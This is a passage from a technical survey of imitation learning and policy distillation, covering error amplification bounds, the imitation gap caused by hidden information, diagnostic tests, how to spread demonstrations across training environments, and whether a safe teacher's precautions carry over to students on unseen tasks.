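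For cloning with the usual log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor can be as large as a constant times $H$, the number of steps in an episode. They prove the same limit for any method that fits the policy one step at a time, whatever its loss function, although the example in that proof has an exponentially small mismatch between the teacher and the best student.

The recordings contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator, a technique from statistics, compares candidate students with each other on whole episodes and achieves a factor that does not grow with $H$. It is hard to compute because it has to find the student that does best against its strongest rival. Rohatgi and colleagues studied a simple family of models that choose each action from a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for this family can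 avoid a factor that grows roughly as some power of the problem's size.

They left open whether a power below one was possible. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) answered this for models with two possible actions per step in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. Their efficient algorithm has a factor of order $\sqrt{H}$, and they prove that no efficient algorithm that returns a student of the given design can do better in general, assuming that some problems in the class NP have no efficient randomized solution.

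Jiang and colleagues also describe a student with a single adjustable number for which cloning gives up accuracy in the *common* environments. Each episode lasts 100 steps. In 99 per cent of episodes the teacher picks one of two actions at random at every step, and in the remaining 1 per cent it always picks action 1. When the student's number is 0, it picks at random everywhere, which matches the teacher exactly in the common episodes. When the number is 1, it picks action 1 with probability 0.525 in common episodes and 0.731 in rare ones.

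Cloning sets the number to 1. Each rare episode adds 100 badly fitted steps to the log loss, and these outweigh the small errors in common episodes. But the student gains almost nothing, since its chance of picking action 1 a hundred times in a row is still less than one in a trillion. Its distance $D$ from the teacher is about four times that of a student that ignores the rare episodes. In the version with 10,000 steps, where one episode in 10,000 is rare, the ratio is about 300.

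An engineer should therefore measure the error in both kinds of environment before assuming that the policy does worse in the rare kind. These theorems concern worst cases and do not establish how often real networks behave this way. They also apply mainly to learning from recordings. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves a milder dependence on episode length for an algorithm that lets the student practise from states the teacher reached, if the set of available policies meets a further condition.

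### Information the student lacks

Hidden information can produce the same tradeoff as limited capacity. If the student in the one-number example has a large network but receives identical input in common and rare environments, its best output is still $\lambda$, and a larger network would not change that.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general version. Many underlying states $s$ may look the same to the student, as one observation $o$. A student that is flexible enough and imitates perfectly then learns the average of what the teacher does in those states:

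$$\pi_S(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_T(a\mid s)\,\big|\,o\big].$$

Each state counts toward the average in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between student and teacher the *imitation gap*.

Their "Poisoned Doors" task shows how badly such an average can perform. An agent faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it and opens with a ten-digit code that is the same in every episode. The other three need no code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The teacher is told which door gives 2 and opens it. The student isn't told, so its best option is to enter the code and collect 1.

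A student that imitates the teacher learns to open one of the three free doors at random. Its expected reward is

$$\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot(-2)=-\tfrac23.$$

In the experiments, pure imitation had an expected score of −0.59 for the best of ten random hyperparameter settings. This student makes the same choice as the teacher a third of the time. A student that goes to the first door never matches the teacher but earns far more. Changing the mix of demonstrations cannot fix this, because the teacher doesn't open the first door in any of them.

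The gap also appears in less contrived tasks. Weihs and colleagues trained students to find a goal on a grid when they could see only a few squares in each direction, and varied how far the teacher could see. Students did nearly as well as their limited view allowed when the teacher saw as far as they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw only slightly further, so a less informed teacher can be better for a student with a limited view.

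A student can sometimes infer from its history what only the teacher can observe, so privileged teachers remain useful. In simulated locomotion experiments, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025, *To Distill or Decide?*) found that whether it is better to copy such a teacher or learn from reward alone depends on how random the hidden dynamics are. They also found that adding motor noise while training the teacher can produce better students.

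Asking the teacher for more labels does not give the student the information it lacks. *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) divides imitation error into a part due to limited capacity and a part due to hidden information. In one of its tasks, a robot searches three drawers for an object whose location only the teacher knows. If the teacher labels every state the student reaches, it tells the student to go to different drawers in situations that look the same to the student. DAgger, which collects labels this way, failed entirely on the simulated tasks.

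On-policy labels are not always this harmful. In *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), DAgger did better than cloning on three of the four tasks with hidden information, but it fell short of the teacher on all four, usually by a wide margin.

### Changing the teacher or the training

One remedy is to let the student stop imitating where imitation cannot work. ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, trains an auxiliary policy that receives the student's observations and does nothing but imitate. Where this policy reproduces the teacher's action well, the student learns mainly from the teacher. Elsewhere it learns mainly from reward by trial and error. The loss in state $s$ is

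$$w(s)\,\ell_{\text{imitation}}(s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,\ell_{\text{reward}}(s),\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is the KL divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary policy, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight on imitation falls.

ADVISOR scored 1 on Poisoned Doors, the best possible result for a student that cannot see which door is good. Reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 0, as expected with 59,049 possible codes. In a realistic indoor simulator, where an agent had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes, against 77 per cent for imitation and 79 per cent for reinforcement learning. When the agent had to find a type of object, ADVISOR succeeded in 30 per cent, against 14 per cent for imitation and 32 per cent for reinforcement learning. ADVISOR needs a reward and a safe place to practise, which many users of imitation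 learning don't have.

Another approach is to train a teacher whose behaviour the student can copy. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward in states where teacher and student disagree. In the paper's demonstration, a shortcut runs through a maze of lava, and only the teacher can tell the path from the lava. A teacher trained without the penalty takes the shortcut and its students fail to follow, whereas the penalized teacher walks around the maze and its students do the same.

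The method also helped a simulated quadrotor fly between pillars using a forward camera. The student succeeded in 46 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for DAgger and 5 per cent for cloning, although every teacher succeeded in over 98 per cent. The penalized teacher had learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, where it would show the obstacles. However, much of the improvement came from other parts of the design, since a version in which the student shared the teacher's final network layers but had no influence on the teacher reached 38 per cent. The results also varied considerably across the three training runs.

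Mammadov and colleagues go further and remove the private information from the teacher's input. In RAIL (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning), two networks encode the teacher's and the student's observations in a shared representation. Training makes the encodings similar when the observations come from the same moment and different when they don't, so the encodings mostly keep what both can observe. The teacher then learns the task from its encoding alone, and the student runs the same policy on its own encoding.

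The table gives student success rates on three of the tasks. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the student sees three squares ahead, while the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares. In CollectHealth, the student uses a camera to search a room for boxes, while the teacher receives their positions.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
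|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Student-informed teacher | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

RAIL's teachers performed about as well as unrestricted ones, so these tasks had a policy that worked well and that the student could copy. But the bottom row shows that on the two grid tasks, a student with no teacher did just as well. RAIL did better than reinforcement learning on CollectHealth and on a fourth task, in which a simulated robot runs while the student sees only half of each image.

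A check on the Corners task supports the explanation. A separate network trained to predict the target corner from the teacher's code was right 25.4 per cent of the time, about chance for four corners. When the researchers let the reward signal adjust the translating networks, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell to 0.28, presumably because the code again contained the private information.

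Both methods require a teacher that engineers can train. With a human teacher, the nearest equivalent is to restrict what the person sees, for instance by having the driver steer from the student's camera feed. If the teacher can't be changed, engineers can be more selective about when they consult it. Kim and colleagues request labels only in states unlike those the teacher visits. On a real robot, their imitation method found the object in the drawers in 66 per cent of 12 attempts. A companion method, which uses reinforcement learning and starts practice from states on the teacher's recovery paths, succeeded every time.

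### Unreliable labels

A teacher may be reliable in ordinary states but much less so in unusual ones. For example, a driver who watches a recording of a skid and says how they would have steered may be guessing, because they cannot feel the car. If the student trains on such labels, it may match the driver more closely in skids and still fail to recover from them.

Weihs and colleagues tested an extreme case in a grid world with rivers of lava, where they made the teacher's labels random whenever the student came close enough to the goal. Although the labels elsewhere were sound, pure imitation's score fell from 0.88 to 0.02, out of a maximum of 1. ADVISOR still scored 0.94, because it could learn from reward where the teacher's actions were unpredictable. In a similar world with walls instead of lava, imitation fell from 0.96 to 0.05 and ADVISOR reached only 0.31.

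The damage from bad labels depends on their pattern. If a driver's steering angles scatter evenly around the right one, the errors average out as data accumulate. If the driver always turns the wrong way in a skid, the student learns to do the same, and more data make it do so more reliably. Two drivers who prefer different routes can also produce inconsistent labels, even though neither has made a mistake.

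### A test for each cause

The first step is to check for a conflict by training the student at two or three mixing shares, with several random seeds each, and measuring its error separately in common and rare environments. There is a conflict only if the error in one kind of environment rises as the error in the other falls. If so, four changes help to identify the cause, and each should leave everything else fixed as far as possible.

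**Enlarging the student** tests whether limited capacity causes the conflict. If it does, a larger network with the same inputs and data should lower the error in one kind of environment without raising it in the other. Checking the error on the training states also helps, because a student that is too small fits even those badly, while one that is short of data may fit them almost perfectly and fail on held-out environments.

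If the limited number of demonstrations causes the conflict, doubling it at the same mixing share should shrink both held-out errors. In the example with 1,000 demonstrations, both would halve. An engineer can run this test in reverse, without collecting new data, by training on half of the existing demonstrations. If the errors hardly change, collecting more of the same data is unlikely to help.

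In a simulator, the engineer can give the student everything the teacher receives, including the input normally hidden from the student. The resulting policy may be useless in deployment, but it shows whether the missing information caused the gap between student and teacher. When Mammadov and colleagues did this with cloning, DAgger and two other methods, all four matched or came close to the teacher on every task. Cloning's score on Corners, for example, rose from 0.24 to 1.00.

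The test can change more than one thing at once. In CollectHealth, the researchers restored the missing input by replacing camera images with a list of box positions, so the student also no longer had to learn to interpret images. The test with the running robot isolates the effect of the missing input better, because the student still worked from images and the researchers only uncovered the hidden half. The difference in total reward between teacher and student then fell from 2,455 to 73.

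The engineer can show the teacher a few hundred states a second time, without the original answers, and count how often the new answers differ. The teacher should have all the information it had the first time, or differences caused by missing information will look like inconsistency. Suppose a driver faced with the same obstacle steers left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent. Two of the driver's answers will agree only 58 per cent of the time, since $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. A student that always steers left will agree with the driver 70 per cent of the time. No student can do better, so an agreement rate of 70 per cent would not be a reason to enlarge the network.

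Relabelling does not detect a teacher that is consistently wrong. To detect one, the engineer has to let the teacher act from a sample of the unusual states and see whether it succeeds.

Several causes can be present at once, so a change that closes only half of the gap has still identified one of them. It is also possible that none of the four changes helps. In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, student networks could not match a teacher with the same architecture, even on the training images. In such a case the optimization is at fault, and no choice of training data is certain to fix it.

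## Choosing the training environments

A team that can collect 1,600 demonstrations could record 800 in each of two rooms, 50 in each of 32, or one in each of 1,600. The teacher chooses every action in all three plans, so they differ only in how they spread the data across environments.

### Why repeats lose their value

The arithmetic is easiest to see for a student that has to learn one number, say the height at which to grip a bottle. Suppose the best height varies from room to room with variance $\sigma_E^2$, because tables and bottles differ. Within a room, the teacher's demonstrations scatter around that room's best height with variance $\sigma_D^2$. A student trained on $K$ demonstrations in each of $M$ rooms learns the average of what it saw, and its expected squared distance from the average over all possible rooms is

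$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{MK}.$$

Recording more demonstrations in the same rooms reduces only the second term. With a variance of 1 between rooms and 4 within a room, the error is about 0.50 for two rooms with 800 demonstrations each and 0.034 for 32 rooms with 50 each. Recording 100 demonstrations in each of the 32 rooms would lower the error by only 4 per cent, while doubling the number of rooms with 50 in each would halve it.

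By this formula, one demonstration in each of 1,600 rooms would be best of all. But a new room costs time. If setting up in one takes as long as recording $c$ demonstrations, the lowest error for a given amount of time comes from

$$K=\sqrt{c\,\sigma_D^2/\sigma_E^2}$$

repeats per room. With $c=100$ and the same variances, that is 20. A less consistent teacher or a longer journey justifies more repeats, though only in proportion to the square root.

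### Robot manipulation in 32 locations

A network learns far more than one number, so the real trade-off has to be measured in experiments. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 human demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran the resulting policies more than 15,000 times on a real robot arm. Most of the work concerned two tasks. In Pour Water, the arm grasps a bottle, tilts it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In Mouse Arrangement, it places a computer mouse on its pad.

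For each task, they recorded 32 objects in one location, one object in 32 locations, and 32 locations that each had their own object. They aimed for 120 demonstrations of each combination of object and location. They then trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these combinations, using all or only a fraction of the demonstrations. A tester who didn't know which policy was running gave each attempt up to three points per step of the task. Every test used locations or objects that were absent from training.

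The raw scores for Pour Water, when location and object both varied, allow a direct comparison of repeats with new environments. The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect.

| Location–object pairs | About 200 demonstrations in total | About 400 | About 800 | About 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | – |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

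With eight pairs, quadrupling the number of demonstrations did not raise the score. With about 1,600 demonstrations in total, 32 pairs gave a score of 0.92 and 16 pairs gave 0.76.

The column for 200 demonstrations is an exception. Spreading so few over 32 pairs leaves about seven for each, and the score was lower than with 8 or 16 pairs. Mouse Arrangement also scored lower with 32 pairs (0.70) than with 16 (0.82). Each score comes from only 40 attempts, so small differences mean little, and the same increase made little difference when only the objects or only the locations varied. Still, the one-number formula predicts a clear gain that did not appear. Training seems to require some minimum amount of data before extra variety helps.

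Lin and colleagues estimate that repeats stop helping at about 50 demonstrations per pair, which is 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Adding data far beyond that point did not help. In a separate collection with four objects in each of 16 locations, the Pour Water score was 0.76 with 200 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

New locations were harder for the policies than new objects. After training on eight objects, they scored about 0.8 on unseen objects in both tasks. After training in eight locations, they scored 0.69 and 0.60 in unseen ones. Recording several objects in each location helped when there were few locations, but made a negligible difference with 16. It therefore makes sense to visit as many locations as possible and take a different object to each.

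Lin and colleagues tested this advice on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, using 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight unseen locations, the policies succeeded in 87.5 and 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 85 and 92.5 per cent on the original tasks. The advice is for single tasks of roughly this difficulty, and they expect more dexterous tasks to need more than 50 demonstrations per pair.

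#### How far to trust the power law

Lin and colleagues summarize the benefit of variety as a power law. If $S$ is the score in unseen settings and $M$ the number of training settings, then

$$1-S\approx\beta M^{-\alpha}.$$

"Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation" forecasts that a score of 0.99 on Mouse Arrangement, with location and object both varying, would require 1,191 location-object pairs. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the paper's raw scores gives $\beta\approx1.26$ and $\alpha\approx0.68$, which reproduces that forecast. On this curve, each doubling of the number of pairs removes 38 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

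The measurements follow the curve only loosely. The shortfall shrank by 2 per cent when the number of pairs went from one to two, and by 62 per cent when it went from 16 to 32. For a single pair, the curve gives a shortfall greater than 1, which is impossible. The paper acknowledges that six points are too few to estimate an error that no amount of variety would remove, and the forecast assumes that there is none. The measurements are good evidence that new environments keep helping up to 32 pairs, but weak evidence about what would happen at 1,000.

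The benefit also depended on the student. Lin and colleagues used a large image-processing network pretrained on many other images, and a policy trained on 32 pairs with it scored 0.90 on Pour Water. The smallest version of the same network scored 0.66, and the large version trained from scratch scored 0.03. If adding locations brings no improvement, the student may be unable to use them.

#### Validation error as a guide

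Comparing data sets by imitation error would take much less work than running a robot. To test whether this works, Lin and colleagues recorded 30 human demonstrations for each test location or object and computed each policy's squared action error on them. This measures fidelity on unseen tasks, in states that the teacher reached.

For Pour Water with both factors varying, the error fell as the score rose (correlation −0.98), so more varied training data improved both fidelity and success. But when only the objects varied, moving to 16 training objects increased the error even though the robot scored higher.

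The error was most misleading in a comparison between training all the image network's parameters and training only a small added set, a method called LoRA. LoRA had a lower error (0.0049 versus 0.006) but a lower score on the robot (0.72 versus 0.90). Lin and colleagues ended up using the error mainly to catch policies with obvious faults.

Because they tested only in unseen settings, their experiments leave open whether the added variety cost any fidelity in the familiar ones.

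### A bound for environments that are rotations of each other

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Zanger and colleagues, 2025) addresses why more training environments should help a student in an environment it has never seen. It proves a result for a case where the relation between familiar and unseen environments is exact.

In one example, a two-jointed robot arm moves in a plane and has to bring its hand to a goal. The environments differ only in where the shoulder sits on a circle around the goal. Rotating the whole scene changes every coordinate the student receives, but the correct forces at the joints stay the same. A good policy therefore has to be *invariant* to rotation, meaning that its action does not change when the scene rotates. The student has to learn this invariance from the training data.

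Let $G$ be the set of all rotations and $B$ the smaller set used in training, for instance 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. (Both are groups in the mathematical sense, so combining two rotations from the set gives another one in it.) The number $\kappa$ measures how well $B$ covers $G$:

$$\kappa=\max_{g\in G}\;\min_{b\in B}\;\lVert\psi(g)-\psi(b)\rVert.$$

Here $\psi(g)$ is the matrix that applies rotation $g$ to a state. The norm is the largest possible distance between the two rotated copies of a unit-length state, and $\kappa$ is the largest distance from any possible rotation to its nearest training rotation. Two rotations that differ by an angle $\varphi$ are $2\sin(\varphi/2)$ apart, so $\kappa$ is easy to calculate for evenly spaced training rotations.

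| Training rotations | Largest angle to the nearest one | $\kappa$ | Return in training environments | Return in unseen environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The return is the total reward in an episode, and the figures are averages over 20 training runs. By symmetry, the teacher would earn the same return at any rotation. In unseen environments, the student trained on two rotations lost about two thirds of that return, and the student trained on eight lost about 5 per cent. The two students' returns in the training environments were almost the same, so comparing only those returns would not have revealed the benefit of adding rotations.

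The teacher was a fixed sequence of joint forces and the arm always started in the same pose, so a second demonstration in the same environment would have been an exact copy of the first and added no information.

#### The bound and its proof

The theorem concerns a student made of $N$ networks, trained separately from different random starting parameters, whose outputs are averaged. Such a group is called an *ensemble*. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

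$$J^{*}-J_S\;\le\;\frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_S)\big)}\left(\kappa\,C_1+\frac{C_2(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible return in the unseen environments and the student's return. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later rewards less weight. $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_S$ limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the student's action can change. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on factors such as the network design and the training data.

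The proof has four steps.

1. The networks are infinitely wide and train until they fit the data. An infinitely large ensemble of them then reproduces the teacher's action in every training state.
2. Every state on the best route through an unseen environment is a rotated copy of a training state, and the right action is the same in both. An earlier theorem on infinite ensembles limits how much the output can change under such a rotation, to $\kappa$ times a constant. The ensemble's action is therefore at most that far from the right one.
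3. Using $N$ networks instead of infinitely many adds a random error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.
4. If the environment and the policies are smooth enough, a limit on the error in each action becomes a limit on the return lost over the episode. The fraction in front of the bracket does this conversion.

The assumptions are strict. The teacher must be optimal in the training environments, though it may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. Its action must be a single number, and the training data must include every state it visits in those environments. The smoothness condition, $\gamma L_T(1+L_S)<1$, is particularly demanding. With $\gamma=0.99$, it allows a small difference between two runs to grow by at most about 1 per cent per step, which excludes most of the compounding errors that make covariate shift dangerous.

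Weltevrede and colleagues point out that even where the assumptions hold, the constants could be large enough to make the bound uninformative. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. They used networks of ordinary size, two joint forces instead of one, and a reward that was not smooth, and the predicted improvement still appeared.

Averaging several students should reduce the second term in the bracket. With four training rotations, the return in unseen environments was 0.78 for one network, 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. A single network trained on eight rotations did better, at 1.11. Averaging does not change $\kappa$, and every network has to run each time the student acts. Averaging is therefore useful mainly when new environments are unavailable or hard to obtain.

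### More varied states from the same environments

Sometimes the set of environments is fixed, as when a company has access to only four warehouses. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore also tested whether more varied states within the same environments could help.

In a harder version of the arm task, the starting pose varied as well as the shoulder position. The basic training set had four environments with one demonstration in each, and the student's return in unseen environments was 0.39. The researchers then added 12 demonstrations from other starting poses at the same four shoulder positions. The return rose to 0.48 when they chose the poses to complete the rotational symmetry, and to 0.49 when they chose them at random, so an engineer apparently does not need to know the symmetry to benefit. But the larger sets had four times as many demonstrations, so variety may not account for the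 whole gain. In the training environments, the return fell from 1.20 to 1.11 with the symmetric poses and 1.14 with the random ones, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The more realistic test was Four Rooms, a grid world in which an agent must go through doorways to reach a goal. The environments differ in the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent. The teacher had learned by trial and error in 200 of them. Reaching the goal is worth 1, and the teacher's average return was 0.92 in those environments and 0.74 in 200 unseen ones.

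Weltevrede and colleagues prepared three training sets of 500,000 states each, all from the 200 familiar environments:

- **Teacher** contains the states from the teacher's ordinary runs.
- **Explore-Go** also contains only states from the teacher's runs, but a second policy, trained purely to explore, first wandered for up to 49 steps. The teacher then took over from wherever the explorer had ended up, and recording began at that point.
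- **Mixed** takes half its states from the teacher's ordinary runs and half from the explorer's.

They trained students on each set in two ways. In the first, the target in every state was the teacher's probability for each action, whichever policy had reached that state and whatever action it had taken there. In unseen environments, students trained this way on either of the varied sets did significantly better than those trained on the Teacher set. An ensemble of ten students trained on the Explore-Go set also did significantly better than the teacher in those environments, an advantage that must have come from not matching the teacher. Collecting the Explore-Go set took only about 12 per cent as many steps as training the teacher had.

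The second way was behavioural cloning, in which the target is the recorded action. Explore-Go data still helped, but Mixed data made the student considerably worse because half of its recorded actions came from the explorer, which earned no reward.

If the teacher never enters a corner of the maze, the Mixed set contains only the explorer's visits to it. If the teacher relabels those states, the student learns the teacher's way out of the corner. If the student clones the recorded actions instead, it learns to explore. In places that both policies visited, cloning also gives the student two sets of actions with no way to tell which policy chose them. Both methods use the same states, so unusual states can help only if the actions attached to them are worth copying.

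This matters for recordings of people, who cannot supply action probabilities for 250,000 states. The Explore-Go procedure is easier to imitate, because a colleague can move the robot arm into an odd position before the demonstrator takes over and starts recording. Lin and colleagues similarly randomized the gripper's height and orientation before each demonstration. They report that without this step, a policy works only from certain positions. They also asked their collectors to perform the task in a standard way, so the starting points varied while the style of movement stayed much the same.

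### Differences the student cannot see

A camera shows that a table is new, but not that the robot's joints have worn or that its load is heavier. When environments differ in ways the camera doesn't show, the right action for the same state can differ between them, so adding environments may not help.

An early example is *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022), which used four simulated walking and hopping robots and varied gravity or body mass between 50 and 150 per cent of normal. Each training setting had its own specialized teacher, which supplied 50 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The researchers trained the students on two or three settings and tested them at 5 per cent intervals across the range.

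The RIME method lets the student practise in each training setting. Auxiliary networks learn to tell the student's behaviour apart from each teacher's, and the student is trained to be harder to tell apart from whichever teacher it currently resembles least. The table gives results for the one-legged Hopper when gravity varied.

| Method | Gravity settings in training | Average return | Lowest return in the range |
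|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 50%, 150% | 2,887 | 2,332 |
| RIME | 50%, 100%, 150% | 3,164 | 2,316 |
| Behavioural cloning | 50%, 150% | 1,130 | 649 |
| Behavioural cloning | 50%, 100%, 150% | 799 | 448 |

Adding the third setting gave the cloned student 50% more data and more variety, but it did worse. Its average return also fell for two of the other three robots when gravity varied. This is likely because the student can't tell how strong gravity is and learns a compromise, since a hop that suits weak gravity is too feeble for strong gravity.

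RIME's choice of environments doesn't explain its advantage over cloning, because both used the same demonstrations. RIME also had ten million steps of practice, while cloning had none. The environments where the student practises seem to matter too. In a preliminary experiment, Chae and colleagues trained a student on demonstrations from several environments but had it practise only under normal conditions. This student was more robust than one trained entirely under normal conditions, but still not satisfactory.

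Training RIME on only the two extreme settings was enough for good performance everywhere between them. Adding a third setting did not always help. For the four-legged Ant under varying gravity, it reduced the lowest return in the range from 3,910 to 3,485. When gravity and mass varied together, Chae and colleagues trained on the four combinations of extreme values and again got good performance across the whole range. They conjecture that combinations of extremes would also suffice for more factors, but the number of combinations doubles with each factor and reaches 1,024 for ten.

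### A procedure for spending the budget

The engineer should first list what will vary once the student is in use, then ask whether each item changes the right action and whether the student can detect it. For the steering student, hedge colour varies but shouldn't affect the steering. The sharpness of a bend does affect it, and the camera shows the bend. Tyre grip also affects it, but a single image may not reveal the grip. Training on more roads should help with hedges and bends. For grip, it is better to first give the student an input that reveals it, such as the car's response to the last few steering commands. Otherwise, demonstrations on ice and on dry tarmac may contradict each other.

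For a factor with a natural scale, such as road width or load, the training set should include both ends of the expected range, because the results of Chae and colleagues concern values between the training settings. Several factors can change at once. When Lin and colleagues changed the location and the object together, performance levelled off after fewer repeats than when they changed only one. With 32 environments and ten two-valued factors, each value can appear in about 16 environments, whereas covering every combination would take 1,024 environments. Some combinations will therefore never occur in training, so the most dangerous ones should each have their own environment.

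Random sampling can miss unusual conditions. If 5 per cent of roads have tram tracks, a random selection of 32 roads has a probability of $0.95^{32}\approx0.19$ of containing none. Deliberately including a road with tram tracks is safer, and how much weight to give it can be decided separately.

When the engineer holds out an environment, its objects should stay out of training too. Environments held out only to choose training settings can return to the training set afterwards. Weltevrede and colleagues tuned their training settings on 150 environments and checked them on another 50. They then trained the final students on all 200 and tested them in 200 new ones.

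The argument for many environments applies to testing as well. In the final Pour Water test of Lin and colleagues, success ranged from 40 to 100 per cent across eight locations. Because of that spread, the average of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points. With five attempts per location, it is also hard to tell whether the worst location was difficult or the robot was unlucky there. If a single bad location would be a serious problem in practice, more attempts are worthwhile.

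A small pilot can then show how many demonstrations to record in each environment. For instance, the engineer could record 100 demonstrations in each of eight environments, train students on 12, 25, 50 and 100 of them per environment, and compare their success in held-out environments. Once more demonstrations per environment stop improving success, the remaining ones should be recorded in new environments. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, eight pairs were enough to show that success levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair.

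The pilot may overestimate how many repeats the full collection needs, because more environments partly make up for fewer repeats. When only the objects varied in Pour Water, using an eighth of the demonstrations cut the score from 0.81 to 0.51 with eight objects, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 with 32.

After that, the engineer can add environments in batches, doubling the number each time, and measure success in both familiar and held-out environments. If success rises in the held-out environments and holds steady in the familiar ones, as it did for the robot arm with more rotations, fidelity and robustness are not in conflict, and only cost limits how many environments to add. If doubling the environments doesn't change success in either group, the student may be too small or lack pretraining, or the environments may differ in ways that don't show up in its inputs. If success rises in the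 held-out environments but falls in the familiar ones, the tests for capacity, data, hidden information and unreliable labels can show whether a different student or teacher would remove the conflict.

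## Checking whether a teacher's safe behaviour carries over to unseen tasks

A student can complete an unseen task without taking the precautions its teacher would have taken, and a success rate that only counts reached goals doesn't show this. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) therefore counted running out of time, an acceptable failure, separately from entering lava, a catastrophe. Their small grid worlds had one goal square and one lava square, and the agents learned from reward, without a teacher. Standard agents trained on 1,000 grids still entered the lava in unseen ones.

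Algorithms designed for safety can also produce policies whose safe behaviour doesn't carry over to unseen tasks. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight algorithms that enforce safety limits during training. In a diabetes simulator, policies that had kept to the limits for the training patients often broke them for new patients.

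A study from May 2026 investigated whether imitation also has this problem, and why. In each of several settings, the researchers prepared a safe teacher and an unsafe teacher that had the same goals but ignored safety, then trained a separate student on each. Both students fitted their training tasks about equally well, but on unseen tasks the safe teacher's student matched its teacher considerably less well than the unsafe teacher's student did.

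### A route around a hazard

Suppose a drone has to fly to a point straight ahead, and an obstacle two metres wide stands halfway there. The obstacle's position changes from task to task. The unsafe teacher always flies straight, while the safe teacher goes round the obstacle's closer end.

| Centre of the obstacle | Unsafe route, halfway | Safe route, halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m left | On the line | On the line |
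| 0.5 m left | On the line | 0.5 m right |
| 0.1 m left | On the line | 0.9 m right |
| 0.1 m right | On the line | 0.9 m left |
| 0.5 m right | On the line | 0.5 m left |
| 1.5 m right | On the line | On the line |

Moving the obstacle by 20 centimetres, from just left of the line to just right of it, moves the safe route by 1.8 metres. A student could fit all six tasks perfectly and still fly into an obstacle placed exactly in the centre, because it interpolates between the routes for the middle two tasks.

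The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. Here the input is the obstacle's position and the output is the route. The constant is zero for the unsafe teacher and infinite for the safe one, whose route jumps from one side to the other. A larger constant generally makes a function harder to learn from examples, because the right answer for one task is a poorer guide to the right answer for a similar one.

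### The theorem

The study's theory concerns a smoother problem, in which the risk is an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind. The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers that changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is the disturbance. Each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. The matrix $Q$ sets the price of each kind of deviation from zero, and $R$ sets the price of control effort. Each task has its own $Q$, while the other matrices stay fixed. One task might penalize errors in height most heavily, for example, and another errors in speed.

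Both teachers act by multiplying the state by a matrix that depends on the task, $u_t=K(Q)\,x_t$. The unsafe teacher's matrix minimizes the total cost when there are no disturbances. The safe teacher's matrix minimizes the worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance size, an approach called $H_\infty$ control. The student has to learn how $K$ depends on $Q$.

The main result compares the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings from $Q$ to $K$:

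$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,\big(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The number $\alpha$, at most 1, is high when a single direction of the state decays most slowly without control, responds most strongly to control and has the lowest penalty on control effort.

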